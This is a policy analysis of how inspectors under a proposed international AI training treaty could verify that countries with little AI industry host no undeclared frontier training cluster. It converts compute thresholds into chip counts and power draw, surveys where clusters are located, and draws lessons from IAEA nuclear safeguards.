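# Verifying that low-capability states host no undeclared frontier AI training cluster

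## What exactly would inspectors have to rule out?

An AI training treaty is a proposed agreement between states to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted versions of one. The limits would have to hold nearly everywhere, because a developer who could not train in one country might move to another. Most countries have no company near the front of AI development, no advanced chip factory and few data centres built for AI. In those countries, inspectors would mostly be trying to establish that there is no large AI cluster the government has not reported.

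Inspectors would have to rule out an undeclared frontier training cluster, which is a set of AI chips linked to work on one job and large enough to train a model near the most capable of its day. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. In a training run, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs take more than 10^26 FLOP.

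Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. This allows a mixed stock of chips to be described with one number, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal in training.

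The host state is the country where the chips are, whoever owns or rents them. A low-capability state has no frontier developer, makes no advanced chips and has little declared AI computing power. A cluster is undeclared if it is above the treaty's reporting threshold and the host state has not reported it. The government may not be lying, since a foreign tenant could have hidden the cluster from it.

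### Checking a site and searching a country

If a government declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips, inspectors have an address, a number to check and an owner who can let them in. They can count the racks, compare serial numbers with sales records and return the next year. Counting is a finite task, though finding out what the chips have been computing is much harder.

If the government declares nothing, inspectors have no list of sites to check and must search the whole country. A country the size of Paraguay covers about 407,000 square kilometres, and the cluster might be in one building. Finding a warehouse empty rules out only that warehouse. A search of the country can give only a probability, such as a nine in ten chance that the methods used would have revealed a cluster of a given size if one were there. This detection probability depends on both the method and the size of the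 cluster. A method that would nearly always catch 300,000 chips may hardly ever catch 5,000. A report of "nothing found" is therefore worth very little unless inspectors also state what size of cluster they would have been likely to find. How confident anyone should be after a clean search also depends on how likely a hidden cluster was to begin with. Inspectors can also raise false alarms, when an apparent sign of a hidden cluster has an innocent cause, and a search of a whole country will produce some.

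Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early detailed scheme for verifying limits on training. Chips would log snapshots of the model they were training, developers would keep records that let inspectors check a run afterwards, and monitors would follow the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up an untracked stock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separated two violations: unauthorised training runs, which can happen in a known data centre, and unauthorised data centres, which somebody first has to find. It listed ten verification methods. A foreign government could use five of them without the host's permission, namely remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need access to sites or special features in the chips. Wasil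 and colleagues assumed an adversary who is actively hiding something, and they warned that coarse energy measurements might catch only large violations. A finding of absence therefore depends on how large a violation must be before inspectors can detect it.

Governments have made little progress on any of this. Neither the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 nor the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, caps training computation or requires signatories to report their clusters. Companies have talked more about actual limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI labs agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards and best practices. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure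 of model strength on which labs could base safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as limits that each lab would adopt for itself. Such promises give inspectors no right to enter a warehouse in a third country.

### From a number of operations to a building

Rules on AI training usually name a number of FLOP. Nobody can photograph a FLOP, so inspectors have to turn the number into chips, and the chips into megawatts. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

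10^26 FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP per second

An H100 in a real training run delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, well below its specification, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

(1.16 × 10^19) ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each H100 accounts for about 1.3 kW once the rest of its server, the network and the cooling are in the sum:

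29,000 × 1.3 kW ≈ 38 MW

A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same 100 days needs ten times as much, about 290,000 chips and 380 MW.

A cheating project could change several of these inputs, most easily the duration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest runs, but those runs were done by companies racing each other. A hidden project that took a year could do 10^26 FLOP with about 7,900 H100s and 10 MW. It could also change the number format. The H100's 8-bit rating is twice its 16-bit rating, and the working speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is about two fifths of the 16-bit figure. A project that trained in 8-bit arithmetic and kept its chips equally busy would need roughly half as many of them, so a treaty that counts FLOP without specifying the number format leaves the required chip count uncertain by a factor of two.

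Real sites offer a check on the power figure. Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images and permits. For Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, it gives 946 MW of power for the computing equipment and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW each. The same calculation gives 0.81 kW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, 0.83 kW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and 1.27 kW for Amazon's New Carlisle site. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, so an H100-equivalent at the first three sites takes between 1.0 and 1.3 kW in all. The 1.3 kW used above is therefore at the top of the range for a cluster of recent Nvidia chips, and a hidden cluster could draw a quarter less than inspectors expect.

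Three reference sizes make the methods easier to compare. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents draws about 6.5 MW and can do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. In the same time, a cluster of 30,000 draws about 40 MW and can do 10^26 FLOP, and one of 300,000 draws about 400 MW and can do 10^27 FLOP.

Even the largest of the three is well short of the biggest known clusters. At 300,000 H100-equivalents, it has about a quarter of the capacity that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2, or a fifth of the 1.5 million given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. These two estimates differ by a third, even though they come from one organisation and nobody is hiding the site, which suggests that chips are hard to count accurately from outside. Training runs are harder to pin down, because labs usually keep the figures secret. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was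 xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the arithmetic above, that is equivalent to running 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

Despite those figures, a 40 MW cluster is large enough to worry about. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He included some models that had pushed the frontier forward, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A cluster of the middle reference size could therefore have trained most of this year's Claude models, one after another.

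The 40 MW figure is what a very good team needs for the final run, and a secret project might need more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. In his earlier *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he had guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is probably Mythos 5, although the Anthropic statement has since led him to cut his estimates for some smaller models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and a secret project in a country with no AI industry would presumably train less efficiently than any of them. The project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts.

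### Where the line falls

The size of cluster that inspectors must rule out depends on where the treaty sets its limit, and proposals and existing laws differ greatly on this. The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

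The higher thresholds come from domestic laws that place duties on developers but don't limit what anyone may train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including those above 10^25 FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. California's SB 53 also starts at 10^26. Anthropic backed that figure at the time but, IT之家 reports, has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25.

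| Where the line falls | H100s needed (100-day run) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | 21 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in the same draft) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW |

At the top of the table inspectors are looking for two ordinary servers of eight chips each, which draw less power than one fast charger for electric cars and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Nobody is going to certify that a country contains no such pair of servers. Scher and colleagues do not rely on searches alone to enforce the line; they would trace existing chips through supply records, mandatory reporting and intelligence work, and follow new ones from the factory. Nor would one such pair be dangerous by itself. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to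 reach 10^24 FLOP. (Many small sites working together are another matter.)

A low legal limit is still useful because it makes an undeclared stock of chips a violation before anyone has trained anything on it, and inspectors don't have to prove what the chips were for. But the limit may be far below the smallest stock that inspectors can rule out. A treaty could forbid an undeclared stock of 17 chips while its inspectorate can confirm only that there is no stock of 30,000, and the inspectorate would do well to say so.

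### A target that shrinks

Each year, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called training computation an imperfect proxy for risk, one that efficiency gains would gradually weaken. These gains also shrink the cluster that inspectors would have to rule out. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes a 400 MW cluster today would take 133 MW in a year, 44 MW in two years and about 5 MW in four. The target would drop from the largest reference size to below the smallest in four years, even without better chips. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49 per cent a year, so the hidden cluster would also get cheaper.

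A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is consistent with published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that work out to roughly three or four times a year.

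Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but acknowledges that the evidence is shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher rate. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, which is close to what would matter to a hidden project. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result relies heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used computation wastefully, so later models were bound to look efficient by comparison.

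| Yearly efficiency gain | 400 MW today becomes, in two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 100 MW | 25 MW |
| 3× | 44 MW | 5 MW |
| 10× | 4 MW | 40 kW |
| 60× | 110 kW | 31 W |

Thirty-one watts is a small fraction of what one H100 draws, so presumably nobody believes the fastest rate can last four years. But inspectors in 2030 would be looking for a high-power industrial site if the rate is two, and for a server room if it is ten.

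Some evidence suggests that small clusters gain less than these averages imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time in small experiments and surveyed the literature for the rest, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They argue that most of the remainder comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than a doubling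 each year. But 10^19 FLOP is only a millionth of 10^25. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would be much smaller than Colossus 2, but it could train at a far larger scale than these experiments did, so it might get most of the gains that come with scale.

The newest data are on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026. Two days later, Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

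If all of that were efficiency, a yearly factor of three would be far too slow, but some of it probably wasn't. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once on much larger runs. To the extent that the loss fell because OpenAI used more computation, a hidden cluster would still need to be just as large. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Kaplan adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so the curve would not show efficiency gains made there. Nesov, in the same reply to backslashN, supposes that the new pretraining methods of 2026 are worth a factor of about three. On that guess, a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP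 would now take 10^26. Three a year is therefore a reasonable working figure, though the recent evidence suggests that if it is wrong, it is more likely to be too slow than too fast.

All this concerns a fixed capability. A secret project that wanted to keep up with unrestricted competitors would need a bigger cluster every year, since Epoch AI finds that the computation behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Under a treaty that holds the frontier still, the project only has to reach a level that was dangerous when the treaty began, and doing so takes less and less computation for as long as research goes on. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into AI algorithms along with the training itself. Plan A, another proposal for slowing AI down, would instead make algorithmic advances public. As backslashN describes the reasoning, monitors would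 be watching every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. After the Anthropic figures, backslashN doubted that this still holds. Another commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A had modelled, and that the pause could not last as long.

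## Why would a large cluster be in a country with little AI industry?

Most of the world's AI chips are in two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries have the remaining 18 per cent. The US lead is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

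A hidden cluster would be tiny beside these totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Eighteen per cent of that is about 3 million, or about a hundred clusters of the middle reference size, 30,000. One such cluster is less than 0.2 per cent of the world total, so rounding would hide it in any national share. Even a cluster of 300,000 would be less than 2 per cent.

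### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI bases its estimate on customs records. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, 何 explains, so analysts can use trade data to track them from there. But customs records list the declared destination, and smugglers later move some chips elsewhere.

Researchers at Oxford looked at nine large cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet from groups of data centres called regions. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions they found in 2025 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* puts the number of countries at 32 and says that more than 150 others have virtually no access to AI computing power. American companies ran 87 of the 132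 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

The method goes back to *Compute North vs. Compute South*, in which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins sorted countries by the best chips that cloud companies offered there and called those with none the "Compute Desert". That label doesn't rule out a private or government cluster. A similar census, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, covers only public clouds because operators of private clusters and government facilities often publish nothing about them. The OECD also warns that its data show whether a type of chip is available in a place, not how many there are. A country with one server of H100s could look the same as a country with 10,000 of them.

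The Oxford count also leaves out the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* mapped 18 of them in early 2026 and said the list was incomplete. And the counts age quickly. Six big cloud companies opened 15 regions in 2025, S&P Global (2026) found, up from eight the year before, with new ones in Chile, Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand. (A new region need not contain AI chips.)

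Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, counted clusters directly. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and the web for any system that, when it first ran, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The leader in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a cluster of about 2,000 would have qualified, and all three reference sizes are well above that threshold. They found about 500 systems. The United States had 75 per cent of the total performance and China 15 per cent, which is close to the customs-based figures.

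Pilz and colleagues searched public sources carefully for AI clusters, but when they compared their total with chip production and sales, they concluded that they had found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Their list included about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, although no treaty gave these companies a reason to hide anything. A country's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it has no cluster.

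The low-capability group also includes rich countries with large grids and plenty of engineers. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), neither Australia nor Italy has a major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. An inspectorate would have to search both, as well as countries where a 40 MW building would be among the biggest users of electricity.

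### Four ways it could happen

A cluster needs chips, money, engineers and electricity, and a host country can import the first three. The chips are the main expense. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster with 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, the three reference sizes would cost about $175 million, $1 billion and $10.5 billion. Few staff have to live nearby. Most data centres have only 30 to 50 permanent jobs, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The engineers who write the training code can log in from another continent.

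| Route | Chips | Money | Engineers | Electricity | What the host lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Imports, usually of American design | Host government | Mostly foreign hires | Host's grid | Chips, experienced engineers and often money |
| Foreign company building abroad | The company's own orders | The company | The company's staff | Host's grid or a private plant | Chips, money and engineers |
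| Major power avoiding inspection at home | Its existing stock | Its own budget | Its own staff | Host's grid or a private plant | Chips, money and engineers |
| Private operator renting out chips | Manufacturers or resellers | Investors and tenants | A small site crew, plus the tenants' own teams | Host's grid | Chips, and often any knowledge of what tenants run |

A national project has to start with a foreign supplier. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Washington think tank CNAS finds it hard to envision any government computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Most countries with a model project adapt a freely downloadable model to their own language, and the 21 projects that CNAS counted as training models from scratch in June 2026 were below the frontier. A government that wanted a secret frontier cluster would therefore be attempting something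 that most of its peers don't attempt even openly.

Foreign companies have little reason to go to most of these countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that how soon a site gets power matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American electricity price to open a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in their model. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), compared 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between them, because most of the cost is hardware, which is priced much the same everywhere. Several developing countries could produce computing power cheaply but would struggle to sell it, because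 buyers want enforceable contracts, stable rules and a government they trust.

This makes an open commercial cluster unlikely in most low-capability states, but it matters less for a hidden one. Whoever runs a secret project has no customers to reassure and would willingly pay 20 per cent more for privacy. They would still have to trust the host not to seize hardware worth perhaps a billion dollars.

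The third route is probably the one inspectors should worry about most, though it hardly exists today because no treaty yet gives a major power a reason to use it. If inspectors began watching American and Chinese data centres closely, each side might worry that the other would move some chips to a friendly country. A small share would be enough. On the shares above, the United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents and China 1.7 million, so a cluster of 30,000 is about a quarter of one per cent of the American stock and less than 2 per cent of the Chinese one. The host would not need an AI industry, since it would only have to provide land and power and keep the site secret.

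If a government honestly fails to declare a cluster, the most likely reason is that a private operator runs it. Neoclouds rent out chips, which TeleGeography says gives anyone access to the hardware for training a model. Microsoft and Google are among their biggest customers. A building's owner, cloud company and tenant can therefore come from three different countries. The host government may know who owns the building and how large its electricity bill is, but not know that one tenant has rented 30,000 chips for the summer.

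### Who would have the records

If the host knows little, inspectors need to ask whoever runs the building. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a registry of data centre projects outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool one standard question about government-backed computing projects for each of 193 countries, followed up by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. The registry lists 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

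| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies accounted for about three quarters of the investment for which Richardson and colleagues could name an operator. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An operator knows how many racks it runs and who pays for them, and a government can often make its own companies hand over records held abroad. So for many of the larger sites, inspectors might learn more from the US government than from the host government.

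A legal claim on an operator is weaker than control of the site, though. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activity on a country's territory from activity by companies headquartered there, and point out that neither alone establishes government control. Vietnam hosts four of the supply-chain positions they track, while Vietnamese companies hold one. Switzerland hosts one, while Swiss companies hold nine. A treaty that required only the host state or only the operator's home state to report would leave gaps in cases like these.

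Over half the projects had no identifiable operator (bottom row of the table), partly because the registry includes plans that had not yet named one. The registry also covers only projects that people chose to announce, and Richardson and colleagues warn that some countries deliberately under-report. It is a good guide to who could answer questions about known sites, but it almost certainly omits any site that its owner wanted to keep secret.

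### How quickly Johor grew

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had almost no data centre capacity in 2020. Singapore paused approvals of large new data centres from 2019 to 2022 to save water and power, so developers went to Johor, where land and electricity were cheap. Then the release of ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for computing power.

| Date | Capacity in operation | Figures from |
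|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Almost zero | AMRO |
| 2023 | 94 MW | Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy |
| 2024 | 397 MW | AMRO |
| Second half of 2025 | About 895 MW | Worked back from the 24 per cent growth that Cushman & Wakefield reports |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | Cushman & Wakefield |

*Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports the consultancy's figures, along with another 602 MW under construction in Johor and 2,486 MW planned. The figures cover data centres of every kind, so they don't translate directly into AI chips, but they do show how fast a place can acquire the buildings and power. In the first half of 2026, Johor added more than 212 MW, enough for five clusters of the middle reference size. A list of low-capability states drawn up in 2023 could reasonably have included Malaysia and would have been badly out of date by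 2026, so inspectors would need to revise such a list every year.

All of this was done openly. *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) describes multibillion-dollar investments announced by companies including Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. The national electricity company advertised a scheme to connect data centres in 12 months, down from more than three years. AMRO reports that by December 2024 the company had applications for over 11,000 MW, about 40 per cent of peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. The government issued planning guidelines in November 2024, aimed mainly at data centres above 1 MW. Property consultants published the acreage and price of the land sales. Anyone who built a 40 MW site in the same way would leave records with a utility, a planning office and a land registry well before the first chip arrived.

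Still, these developers had reason to seek publicity, which helped them get tenants and tax breaks. A secret builder would avoid the press but might still have to deal with the electric utility. Even with the publicity, total capacity was unclear. Chandler cites more than 1,500 MW for 2024, nearly four times AMRO's figure, apparently because the higher number includes capacity that was not yet running. The public also saw mostly buildings rather than chips. Epoch AI has since found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia to China during the same boom.

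A cluster may also be easier to hide in a busy data-centre hub than in a country with few data centres. A 40 MW hall would be less than 4 per cent of Johor's capacity, and one more delivery of servers there would attract little attention. In a country with no other data centre of that size, the same hall would be the first place to check.

### Renting instead of hosting

A government can train a model on a cluster in another country. Chandler explains that training involves long computations with no user waiting for a reply, so the chips can be thousands of miles from the people using them. Pilz and colleagues similarly note, about their national totals, that a cluster's location doesn't establish who owns or uses it.

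Renting is also much cheaper than building. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s for 100 days takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting would cost about $140 million, while buying the chips would cost roughly $1 billion. Export controls don't necessarily prevent renting either. According to Epoch AI, American rules as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud chips located outside China, including types they could not legally import.

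A government can train a model on chips rented in another country, so a search that finds no cluster within its borders cannot show that it trains nothing. Because the evidence of a rented run would be with the cloud company and in the state where the chips are, a treaty would have to make that state report large cloud customers as well as large data centers. Inspectors who do find an undeclared cluster in a low-capability state will still have to determine whose it is.

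## How do nuclear inspectors conclude that nothing is hidden?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more practice than anyone at judging whether a whole country is hiding something. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and agreed to IAEA checks, called safeguards. Most of the states it checks have little or no nuclear industry, much as most members of an AI treaty would have few AI chips.

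### From declared material to a whole country

Safeguards start with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires the state to report all the nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors compare the report with their own measurements, seals and camera footage. The agreement legally covers all of the state's nuclear material, including any it has failed to report, but inspectors working under it mostly visit the places the state has reported. They can be fairly sure that nobody has removed uranium from those places, but much less sure that there is no uranium anywhere else.

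To look for undeclared material, the IAEA relies on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose standard text its board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it also reports its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make parts for enrichment equipment, and exports of specialised equipment. Under "complementary access", inspectors can visit the places in these wider declarations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs at other locations that they name. They still can't search the country freely, and they would need separate approval from the board to sample the environment over a wide area.

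IAEA staff then evaluate everything they know about the state, including tips about suspect sites that national intelligence agencies volunteer (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). For each state, staff map the routes by which it could get enough material for a bomb, such as taking fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). To keep the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model undeclared facility, with standard processing times and a list of the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run one.

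Routes that would take two years or less count as near term, and those that would take five years or more count as long term. The agency sets higher detection targets for short routes and for those that involve more sensitive material, and staff choose visits and desk research to meet these targets. By June 2025 the agency had applied the current version of this method to 45 states, all of which had already passed the full evaluation described below. The switch to this version had to fit within existing resources, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of these states.

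The agency's effort is small for a worldwide search. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The images average about 15 for each of 191 states, which is enough to monitor a few known or suspected sites but not to search a whole country.

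An AI inspectorate could borrow much of this. It could define a model undeclared cluster, perhaps of the middle reference size, and list the chips, power, cooling and staff a state would need to run it. Sorting states by how long they would need to build one is harder. The nuclear estimates depend heavily on a state's own industry, which takes years to build, whereas an AI project can import most of what it needs and, as in Malaysia, may get a grid connection within a year. Under the IAEA's categories, almost any state with a decent grid would be near term, and inspectors would have little besides each state's politics and spare power to rank them by.

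The amount of nuclear material inspectors must look for also stays the same. The IAEA has long used 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount a state would need for one bomb, and that figure remains useful despite better engineering. The cluster needed for a given AI capability, however, may shrink by a factor of three every year.

### The broader conclusion

If the evaluation turns up no sign that anyone has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Without it, the agency vouches only for the material that the state has declared. The IAEA published these results for 2024:

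| States with a comprehensive agreement | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| No Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Original small quantities protocol (explained below) | 15 | Nothing |

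For 2025 the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). So after more than two decades of work, the agency has reached this conclusion for fewer than half of the states with comprehensive agreements, while an AI inspectorate would want to reach a similar one for all of them.

The agency sets no deadline for an evaluation, and the wait for a broader conclusion varies widely. Japan's Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999, and the agency drew the conclusion for 2003. South Africa waited from 2002 to 2010. Morocco, whose protocol dates from 2011, received its first broader conclusion for 2024. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has had a protocol since December 2010 and has now received the conclusion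 for a fourth year. That puts its first at about 2022.

Those waits range from four to 13 years. Even in four years, the target could shrink from the largest reference size to below the smallest, and a place like Johor could develop a data-centre industry. An AI inspectorate would have to reach its first findings much faster than the IAEA does, and presumably on thinner evidence.

The broader conclusion also covers only one year. The European Union regretted that the agency could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found nothing there to suggest a weapons effort. It could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment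 plant, its report says* (2026). The lack of a conclusion is not a finding of concealment in either country, and an AI inspectorate would also need to be able to report that it doesn't know.

The IAEA attaches no probability to the broader conclusion. It sets detection targets internally, but it words its public finding the same way for a state with dozens of reactors as for one with a few radioactive sources in hospitals. Governments have accepted this for decades, but they might not accept it for AI clusters, because the smallest cluster inspectors can rule out varies so much between methods.

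### The light regime for states with almost nothing

In 1974 the IAEA standardised a way to avoid inspecting states with very little nuclear material. A state below set limits, such as 10 tonnes in the case of natural uranium, could add a small quantities protocol to its comprehensive agreement. The protocol's original text suspended two central parts of that agreement: the state's duty to send an initial report of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to verify material there.

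The IAEA excused the state from the checks that would have shown whether it still had very little nuclear material, and it did so on the basis of the state's own claim. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revision. The revised text restores the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, and it is not available to a state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one.

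The IAEA could not impose the new text without each state's agreement. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original. These 99 states are more than half of all those with comprehensive agreements. The agency no longer draws any conclusion for states on the original text. In June 2026 the European Union was still calling on those states to amend it or give it up, as was Australia in *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

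Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, which had each been building a first research reactor, outgrew their protocols and gave them up in 2024. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched to the revised text the same year, and Cyprus, Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did so in the first half of 2025.

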